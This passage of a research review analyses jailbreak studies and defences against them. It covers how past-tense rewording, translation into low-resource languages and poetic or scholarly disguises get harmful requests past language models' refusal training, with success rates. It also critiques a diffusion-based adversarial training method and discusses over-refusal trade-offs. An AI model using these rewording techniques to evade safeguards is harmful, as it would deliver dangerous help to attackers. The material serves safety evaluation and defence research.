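| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
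| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

The rise from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o reflects both the past-tense rewording and the use of up to 20 attempts per request. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, which is a better comparison with the 1%. If every attempt on every request had the same 57% chance of success, practically all 100 requests would have succeeded within 20 attempts. Twelve did not, so some requests must be much harder to get answered than others. Success rates were lower for harassment, disinformation and adult content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more conspicuous words.

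R2D2 is the only model in the table with adversarial training. The attack used in that training, GCG, only adds suffixes and does not reword requests in the past tense. Past-tense requests broke R2D2 more often than any other model according to the GPT-4 judge, and third most often according to the Llama-3 judge, behind GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. R2D2 also answered 23% of the direct requests. Its results show that adversarial training against suffixes need not protect against a simple rewording, but a single model is little evidence of how adversarially trained models compare with others.

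Training had fixed other weaknesses between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. Suffixes that GCG had optimised on a different model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the Llama-3 judge. By the same judge, rewording requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o.

The future tense worked less well than the past tense on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations: refusal training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. (The future-tense instructions printed in their appendix are a copy of the past-tense ones. This must be a slip, since identical instructions could hardly have produced 53% and 5% on the same model.)

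The o1 models reason at length before they answer, but this did not lower their attack success rates much. However, their answers were often less useful to an attacker, for example because they stayed general. OpenAI also ran a separate filter in front of these models, and it had the same weakness, blocking 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals

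These failures could mean that safety training lacked past-tense examples, or that the models cannot learn to recognise harm in that form. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. Each training mix also included ordinary conversations, from about 900 to 19,300, to stop the model from refusing everything. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics.

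| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense requests broken in 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

(The 74% seems to come from all 100 requests and the other rates from the 50 test requests.)

The result supports missing data as the explanation. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, with no search for damaging changes, the same model learned to refuse harmful requests it had not seen in fine-tuning. The main obstacle therefore cannot have been limited model capacity or a weak attack.

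Part of the improvement probably comes from general caution. A model that declines 61% of harmless requests on sensitive topics will also decline harmful ones in any tense. The 2% mix is the most informative because it cut the attack success rate by 50 points while raising over-refusal by only three points. A firmer test would have been to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same number of present-tense refusals. If that copy had improved as much, the benefit would have come from the additional refusals, not their tense.

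The test was also narrow because GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the rewordings for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned model saw new requests reworded in a familiar way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not report how it handled other rewordings, or harmless questions about history, which a model might learn to refuse because of their tense. The result of 0 failures in 50 requests is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

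### Translated requests since 2023

Translated requests were an early example of the same problem. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful instructions machine-translated into twelve languages. The replies were translated back, and people labelled each one as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with under 1% of the instructions in English, but with between 16% and 53% in each of four *low-resource* languages (those with little text available for training).

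The 79% figure is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of those four languages. An attacker who picked one of the four at random would have succeeded about 35% of the time. Counted the same way as the 79%, the rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot. Yong and colleagues attributed the gap to safety training that had concentrated on English, although they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

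Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that refusal training generalises well across languages but not across tenses, and suggested that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages. The GPT-4 results support this for widely used languages but contradict it for less widely used ones.

Several current models have largely lost this weakness. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 HarmBench requests in up to 60 languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and the percentage of closely matched harmless requests it refused.

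| Model | Original English | Average after translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo refused every English request in the set, so an English-only test would have missed its failures in other languages. Llama was weakest in English. GPT-OSS had a low rate but also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Human raters agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked, so the true over-refusal rates may be lower. The judge model was related to GPT-OSS, but two judges from another model family gave results in the same direction on a smaller sample.

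These averages are not comparable with the 79% for GPT-4, which allowed four attempts. If a model's average rate is 0.4%, an attacker who tried each request once in each of the 60 languages could break at most about 24% of requests, since $60 \times 0.4\% = 24\%$. The figure could be far lower if the attacker breaks the same few requests in every language.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results for commercial models. They tested 61 configurations (models with particular sampling settings) from five model families in ten languages. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, so the reversal involves only a few models. They checked whether Grok had failed to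 understand the other languages, but this explained very little of the difference.

Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced generic terms in the translated requests with local groups, institutions and events. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, the local and generic versions broke models about equally often. But among requests where at least one version broke a model, both versions did so less than half the time. The local versions thus exposed failures that translation alone had missed, so a low failure rate on translated requests does not mean that the test inputs cover a language well.

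Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned several smaller models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, without using an attack. A second stage trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. On the multilingual HarmBench test, the attack success rate of Olmo-3-7B fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, while over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. The attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 15.9% to 2.0% with almost no increase in over-refusal on that test, but its score on a set of mathematics problems dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. The models improved almost as much in languages absent from the training set as in those it included, so a developer may be able to reduce coverage error without examples in every language.

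### How much depends on the judge

A judge that mistakes a useless answer for a harmful one can create an apparent safety gap. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the low-resource-language test on three small open models. The attack success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. They also reviewed 50 replies from one of the models, selected by a separate scoring model, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

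The 2023 results for GPT-4 avoid this flaw because the people who labelled the replies had a separate category for unclear ones. In two of the low-resource languages, about two thirds of replies fell into that category. The past-tense results are more likely to have the flaw. The two model judges differed by 23 points on GPT-4o, which gives some idea of the uncertainty, but even the lower figure, 65%, is far above the 1% for direct requests.

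*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested how well six methods of judging answers agreed with human labels. Methods that asked a model for a single verdict, including JailbreakBench's, agreed less well than more structured ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used JailbreakBench's instructions for their Llama-3 judge, so that judge's lower rates are not necessarily the accurate ones.

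### Poems and other literary styles

Changes of style affected recent models more than translation did. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models with harmful requests in verse. Poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and automatic conversions about 43%.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026), extended the test to 31 models and five literary or scholarly styles. Direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, while rewritten ones succeeded 36.8% to about 65% of the time, depending on the style. Each prompt was a single message written without knowledge of the target model, so repeated attempts do not explain the difference.

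Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on rewritten requests, 16.7%, while several other developers' models were above 65%. Every developer's models did worse on rewritten requests than on direct ones.

The cause is harder to identify here than in the past-tense study, because the prompts changed the style of a request, hid its purpose and gave the model an analytical task to perform on the text. A model might fail because its training included no harmful requests in that form, or because the task keeps it from detecting a purpose it would otherwise detect. Galisai and colleagues designed the benchmark to exploit both weaknesses, and they did not fine-tune any model on the new styles to test whether examples would be enough to prevent these failures.

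In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high share of single-message harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. These claims are general, so they cannot replace independent tests of particular rewordings. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that changing a request's tense still has an effect, but that the effect varies with the kind of harm and may be weaker on the strongest models when the attacker has few attempts.

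The evidence of improvement is strongest for translated requests, at least on some models. Disguising requests as literature still worked on most of the models that Galisai and colleagues tested.

### From success rates to population risk

These success rates don't measure population robust risk. Most of the models had refusal training but no known adversarial training, so their failures show that safety training can miss whole kinds of input, not how much adversarial training misses. The tests also weight every reworded request equally, whereas population risk depends on how often each kind of request occurs.

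Suppose that each harmful request reaches GPT-4o once, that a share $s$ of them is in the past tense, and that the model answers 57% of those and 1% of the rest. The average failure rate is then

$$0.57\,s + 0.01\,(1-s) = 0.01 + 0.56\,s.$$

The average is about 1.6% if 1% of harmful requests are in the past tense, and 6.6% if 10% are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not estimate the actual share.

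Past-tense questions are ordinary English, but whether they are "within the distribution" depends on which distribution is meant. Hu and colleagues start from all natural-language prompt-response pairs. Questions about the past may be common there because so much writing describes past events, even if few chatbot users phrase harmful requests that way. A scholastic disguise is presumably rare in both distributions, but could become common among attackers who read that it works. People who speak a low-resource language may send most of their requests in it. The same failure can therefore add almost nothing to one service's population risk and a great deal to another's.

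Allowing many attempts per request makes the comparison with population risk even harder. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without rewording them and sampled 100 answers to each. Their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A high rate over many attempts may therefore reflect occasional failures on familiar wordings as well as the effect of unfamiliar ones.

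### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Even with a stated distribution of inputs, a test may be too small to contain the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the failures such inputs cause without observing them. Their method uses the probability $p$ that the model's answer to a given request shows the harmful behaviour. A model may refuse two requests in a test when $p$ is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second, and a count of failures would miss this difference.

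They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail is close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives

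$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-1/|a|}, \qquad C = e^{-b/|a|}.$$

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a probability of failure of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in the number of requests halved the exponent, and the straight line implies that each further tenfold increase will halve it again. One request in 10,000 should therefore reach 1%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10%. A test that sampled one answer for each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no failures.

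Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts with generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, $p$ was the probability of one specific harmful output, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for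 the straight-line method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method addresses sampling error but not coverage error. It assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Even if both assumptions hold, a rare kind of input can make the forecast wrong. If one request in 10,000 is in the past tense, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none. The line would then reflect only the other requests, although a deployment of 100,000 requests would include about ten in the past tense.

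In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed this problem and tested the method on real user prompts labelled "toxic". They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than a harmful answer, but the prompts were more natural than the machine-written ones in the original experiments. Schwarzer and Niekum then fine-tuned models to make their rare failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks.

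Another way to estimate the risk is to improve the measurement for each request. At a failure probability of one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi'(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to an answer $y$, and $h(y) = 1$ marks a harmful one, then

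$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right].$$

The unsafe version often produces harmful answers, and the ratio corrects for this. About 500 samples are then enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate still applies only to the request tested.

OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies estimates the average risk on the distribution of those conversations, and OpenAI can compare this estimate with the rate it observes after release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method measures very rare failures poorly. Because the sample comes from past conversations,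 it also lacks rewordings that attackers discover later.

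## An experiment that changes the data and the attack separately

Hu and colleagues compared four versions of Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to separate the effect of missing prompts from that of a weak attack. The versions were the original, one trained on new prompts, one trained against an embedding attack, and one trained with both. For each version trained with only one change, one of the five test attacks still succeeded on 88% of requests, but the attack was different for each version. Only the version trained with both had substantial protection against all five.

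The preprint is dated 19 February 2026. In April, Hu and colleagues presented the work as a poster at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The workshop's reviewers did not know who had written the papers, and its accepted papers do not count as formal publications. The conference listing has almost the same abstract as the preprint and gives no sign of revised results.

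### From a harmful answer to a prompt

Hu and colleagues call their method *distributional adversarial training* (DAT). It takes the continuous adversarial training of Xhonneux and colleagues and starts it from different prompts.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so finding a prompt that leads to a given answer requires a search, whereas a diffusion language model can fill in the prompt directly. If the fixed answer is "Sure, here is how to open a lock without its key", the model might fill the space before it with a plain request, a scene from a crime story or a question about how burglars worked a century ago.

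The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one of the 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training portion, with an answer that starts to comply.
2. Keep the answer fixed and have LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, write 1,000 prompts for it.
3. Send each prompt to the model that needs protection, and have an automated judge score the reply for harmfulness.
4. Keep the 16 prompts that worked best, which gives 1,600 prompts in total.
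5. Run continuous adversarial training on those prompts, mixed with an equal share of ordinary conversations.

Elsewhere the paper instead describes step 3 as a ranking by the probability the model gives the fixed answer. Under both descriptions, the filter keeps prompts that work on this particular model.

Steps 1 to 4 happen once, before training begins. The embedding attack adapts to the model throughout training, but the list of prompts stays the same. If training makes the model vulnerable to a new kind of prompt, the list will not include it.

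### The training loss

With $p(x \mid y_{\mathrm{harm}})$ for the diffusion model's distribution of prompts, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{\mathrm{harm}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid y_{\mathrm{harm}})}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{harm}}\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{safe}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Suppose that under attack the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the refusal a probability of 0.1. The expression inside the maximum is then $\log 0.2 - \log 0.1$, or about 0.7. If training changes the probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9, the expression falls to about −6.8. In the actual runs, the two logarithms also had weights. For Llama3-8B both weights were 0.5, and for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, they were 0.3 for the harmful answer and 0.7 for the refusal.

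The term $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{ret}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the parameters before training, and $D_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is a public set of conversations called UltraChat200k. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the old and new models give every reply the same probability, and it grows quickly when the new model gives low probability to replies that were likely under the old one. For a simplified example, suppose the only possible replies are to answer or to refuse, and the old model answers 99% of the time. The divergence is about 0.64 if the new model refuses half the time, and about 4.5 if it refuses 99% of the time.

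Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had put on the loss, so only $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ restrains the model. That term applies to everyday conversations, which probably contain few questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. A model could therefore start refusing such questions with little penalty.

### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues call a prompt *data-specific* if it has a high probability under $\tilde q$, the distribution of natural prompts that go with harmful responses. A *model-specific* prompt, such as one with a gibberish suffix from GCG, has a low probability under $\tilde q$ but still gets a harmful answer from an individual model. They reason that models learn from much the same text, so a data-specific prompt should work on many of them, while a prompt that exploits one model's parameters should not.

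The definition combines two properties that can diverge. By Bayes' rule,

$$\tilde q(x) = \frac{q(x)\,\Pr(\text{harmful response}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{harmful response})},$$

so the probability depends both on how common a prompt is and on how often a harmful response follows it. Suppose that one prompt in a million has a certain wording, which leads to harm half the time, and that one in a billion has another wording, which always does. The common wording is 500 times as probable under $\tilde q$, yet an attacker would choose the rare one.

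Hu and colleagues tested for transfer by generating attacks on Llama3-8B and trying them on five other models. Diffusion-generated prompts succeeded considerably more often than GCG suffixes or random character changes. This is good evidence that the models share these weaknesses, although two of the five were defended versions of Llama3-8B. It is weaker evidence that the prompts are common in natural language, because models can also fail on the same prompts when their developers left the same gaps in refusal training.

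The evidence for diversity comes from a sentence-embedding model, which maps prompts with similar meanings to vectors that point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between two diffusion-generated prompts was 0.178, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. GCG suffixes and random character changes gave higher similarities, as expected, because both attacks keep most of the original request. Off-topic prompts would also look diverse by this measure, so it is useful only alongside the transfer results.

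Random character changes are hard to classify in this scheme. Hu and colleagues list them as a model-specific attack in one part of the paper and call them model-unspecific in another. The attack scrambles text without using the model, and the model affects only which scrambled versions work. The same is true of the 16 prompts that survive the filter.

### Four versions of Llama3-8B

For the main test, Hu and colleagues ran five attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench:

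- GCG optimises a suffix.
- PAIR uses another language model, here Gemma 3 12B, to rewrite the request for up to 20 rounds.
- Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to the characters, such as scrambled words and odd capital letters.
- The direct attack repeats the unchanged request 1,000 times.
- Inpainting uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions from the XSTest test that the model still answered.

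| Training | Inpainting | Best-of-N | GCG | PAIR | Direct | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 98 | 99 | 39 | 30 | 33 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding attack only | 88 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 46.4 |
| New prompts only | 23 | 88 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 32 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 36 | 46.4 |

The embedding attack eliminated failures on random character changes but left the model open to diffusion-generated prompts. The new prompts had the opposite effect. The two changes did equally well against PAIR. Adding the embedding attack to the new prompts seems to have made the model slightly worse on Inpainting than the new prompts alone (32% compared with 23%), but a difference of nine requests in 100 could be chance.

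In the "any attack" column, either change alone lowers the rate from 100% to 88%, and adding the other lowers it to 36%. The column counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, so fixing one weakness does little while another remains. Earlier work on language models had mostly improved the attack, so adding new prompts now looks like the bigger improvement. If researchers had started with new prompts, adding the embedding attack would have produced the same 52-point drop.

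The top row is an imperfect control because it is the released model with no further training, whereas the model in the third row trained on 1,600 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Some of the fall from 98% to 23% may come from extra refusal training, whichever prompts were used. A proper control would have received refusal training on HarmBench's original prompts without an attack. The second and fourth rows avoid this problem because both models trained against an embedding attack. Between those rows, the new prompts lowered the Inpainting rate from 88% to 32%, which is the best estimate of their effect.

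The table also does not separate the data-approximation gap from the inner-maximisation error. A scrambled request usually has a different number of tokens from the original, so no shift of the original embeddings can produce it. Training against the embedding attack still cut the Best-of-N rate from 88% to 0%, on inputs that this attack could not have found. With $\Delta$ defined as embedding shifts, those failures belonged to the data-approximation gap, so the training reduced that gap. Stronger attacks can therefore make up for some missing data.

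### How much depends on one test attack

Other defences did much worse than DAT when any successful attack counted. On Llama3-8B, the rate was 77% for *MixAT* and 94% for both latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, a method that redirects a model's internal representations of harmful requests towards refusal. Almost all of DAT's advantage over *MixAT* and continuous training comes from Inpainting.

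The share of requests broken by at least one of the other four attacks must lie between the highest of the four published rates and the sum of all four. The following table gives that range, in percentages, for the three adversarial training methods that Hu and colleagues tested on both models.

| Model | Method | Inpainting | Any of the other four | Any of the five | Harmless questions answered |
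|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Continuous training | 88 | 13–17 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B | *MixAT* | 77 | 4–10 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 32 | 8–18 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Continuous training | 92 | 14–34 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | *MixAT* | 75 | 5–7 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 14 | 5–8 | 18 | 46.4 |

Without Inpainting, the Llama3-8B results don't show that DAT is better than the other two methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT beats continuous training and is about level with *MixAT*.

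DAT trained on prompts from a diffusion model, and Inpainting tests it with prompts from the same kind of generator. The test requests come from a different benchmark, so the model had to handle new subjects, although Hu and colleagues do not report checking the two lists for overlap. But the test prompts still have the generator's patterns of wording. The result is therefore about $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$, the risk on generated prompts, and does not show how far $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is from $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$.

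PAIR is the closest the experiment comes to an independent test of natural rewordings, because an ordinary language model writes its prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate was 14% against continuous training and 0% against DAT, a difference too large to be due to chance. On Llama3-8B, the rates were 13% and 8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and *MixAT* did better than either at 3%. PAIR made only 20 attempts on each request, so its low rates are not directly comparable with the Inpainting rates.

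The large number of attempts also makes it hard to infer an average risk from these results. If Inpainting tried all 1,024 prompts on each request, DAT's 32% means that at least one prompt worked on 32 of the 100 requests. The average success rate of a single prompt could then be anywhere from $32/102{,}400$, or 0.03%, to 32%. For continuous training, the range is 0.09% to 88%. DAT probably has the lower average, but Hu and colleagues do not report either average, so the experiment does not show how much the new prompts reduced even the generated-prompt risk.

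### How many prompts, and which ones

In a separate experiment on Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues varied the number of different diffusion-generated prompts per behaviour. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests with one prompt per behaviour and on 22% with 16.

The 88% for continuous training can serve as a baseline if that model had one original prompt per behaviour. In that case, replacing each original with one generated prompt lowered the rate by 34 points, and adding 15 more generated prompts per behaviour lowered it by another 32. So the source of the prompts and their number seem to have mattered about equally for this attack. The source corresponds to coverage error and the number to sampling error, both measured against the diffusion model's distribution. The comparison is rough because the runs probably differed in other ways too.

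For DAT with 16 prompts per behaviour, the main table gives a success rate of 32%, while the experiment on the number of prompts gives 22%. The models in that experiment also answered fewer of the harmless XSTest questions, around 40% compared with 46.4% for DAT in the main table. Hu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but they probably used settings in the experiment that made the model more cautious, which lowers the success rate of every attack. With 100 requests, chance could also account for much of a ten-point difference.

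The other experiment on prompts compared training on the best 16 of the 1,000 candidates with training on the worst 16, using models that answered harmless questions at equal rates. The Inpainting rate was 22% with the best prompts and 61% with the worst. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of the distribution that actually leads to harm. They also report that one good prompt per behaviour did better than 16 bad ones, but the two rates, 54% and 61%, are too close to tell apart with 100 requests.

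The worst prompts failed even on the unprotected model. Since the generated prompts vary in linguistic quality, some of the worst may be garbled or about something else, and the model may well have learned little from them. Even so, 61% is well below the 88% for continuous training on the original prompts. Unless the more cautious settings explain the difference, the variety of the prompts helped by itself.

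The filter also makes the result ambiguous, because generating 1,000 wordings and keeping the ones that break the model is a search for damaging inputs, much like a prompt-level attack. If $\Delta$ includes every prompt that could lead to the same answer, then DAT has improved the inner maximisation, and the "new prompts only" model in the main comparison was already trained against an attack.

Training on 16 unfiltered prompts per behaviour, drawn at random, would help to distinguish these readings. Hu and colleagues report results only for the best 16 and the worst 16. If the random prompts worked nearly as well as the best, the gain would come from covering more of the distribution. If they worked no better than the worst, it would come from finding prompts that break the model.

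### The cost in refused questions

Llama3-8B answered 46.4% of harmless XSTest questions after either DAT or continuous training, so DAT's success on Inpainting doesn't come only from refusing more often. But both rates are about 20 points below the original model's, and a model that declines more than half of these questions would frustrate many users.

Hu and colleagues varied the weight on $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the number of attack steps to trace the trade-off between helpfulness and robustness. DAT was more robust to Inpainting than continuous training and *MixAT* at each level of helpfulness they compared. With settings that kept helpfulness close to the original level, DAT was about as robust as those methods were with settings that led to many more refusals. This comparison also used only the Inpainting attack.

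DAT hardly changed Llama3-8B's general ability. The model scored 63.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 63.8% before training. DAT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.6 points on a set of easy science questions, whereas continuous training lowered them by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-14B also answered 8 percentage points fewer of the XSTest prompts after DAT than after continuous training, so greater caution could explain some of DAT's lower attack success rates on that model.

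### Other differences between the runs

Hu and colleagues write that they tuned all settings on continuous training, reused them for DAT, and gave each model they trained the same number of parameter updates. The settings they list do not quite match this. On Llama3-8B, continuous training used twice DAT's learning rate and batch size, and its weight on the retained behaviour was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for DAT. They list no separate settings for the model trained on new prompts without an attack.

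These differences seem unlikely to explain the main result. With a higher learning rate and a weaker pull towards the original model, continuous training would normally produce more refusals, which should have helped it against Inpainting. The different settings could explain small gaps, such as 4% versus 8% under GCG.

The problem is more serious on Qwen2.5-14B because DAT ran 40 attack steps and continuous training ran only 20, so the attack changed along with the prompts. The fall from 93% to 18% shows that the combined changes worked on another model, but not how much of the improvement came from the prompts. Qwen2.5-14B was also never trained on the new prompts alone.

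The comparison with *MixAT* is even less controlled, because Hu and colleagues tested weights its developers had released and did not retrain them. The difference between 36% and 77% therefore reflects everything the two teams did differently, including their data, loss functions and settings.

### An attack with no size limit

Hu and colleagues dropped the usual limit on embedding changes so they would have one fewer setting to tune. If an unlimited attack found the exact maximum, the choice of training prompts would hardly matter.

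Fu and Wang cite a theoretical result that supports taking this problem seriously. When a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt, an attacker who can change a single example without limit can make it predict whatever the attacker wants. If the inner problem is taken literally, with no limit on the attacker, the attack may therefore succeed from every starting prompt. The data-approximation gap would then be close to zero and the inner-maximisation error would be very large, which is the reverse of what Hu and colleagues say about existing methods.

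Their own results show that the attack did not reach the same maximum from every starting prompt. With 20 attack steps in both cases, changing the starting prompts lowered the Inpainting rate on Llama3-8B from 88% to 32%. The attack must have stayed close enough to each prompt for its wording to matter, so in practice the number and size of the steps limited how far it moved.

It is unclear how far 20 steps can move an embedding. The listed step size is 0.1. If each step changes every number in the embedding by that amount, as in PGD on images, 20 steps can change a number by up to 2. Hu and colleagues do not say how this compares with the distance between real token embeddings. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT used 40 steps and could move an embedding twice as far as continuous training, which used 20. The effective perturbation set therefore differed between the methods on that model, as did the boundary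 between the two errors.

### The missing past-tense and translation tests

Hu and colleagues introduce their method as a way to address two failures, on requests in the past tense and on requests in other languages, but their experiments include neither kind of request.

The past-tense test would be easy to add. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues also used, so the same rewordings could be tested on all four versions of Llama3-8B. If the attack's success rate were well below that of continuous training when DAT was used, that would be much better evidence of smaller coverage error than the Inpainting results, because the rewordings would come from a different source.

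DAT may help less with translated requests because its diffusion model writes prompts to fit a given answer. Prompts and answers are usually in the same language, so even a perfect model of $q(x \mid y)$ would rarely write Zulu prompts for English answers. To cover other languages, a developer would probably need to start with harmful answers in those languages.

Other teams can run these tests with the trained weights that Jonas Dornbusch, one of the paper's two lead authors, has uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

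## Other attempts to train language models beyond a fixed set

Two studies from 2026 directly tested whether wider coverage helps by training a defence on some kinds of attack and testing it on the rest. Their results were nearly opposite. Both kept the language model's parameters fixed and trained only a small module that alters the model's internal calculations, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training, which changes the model itself.

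### Steering trained on some attacks and tested on others

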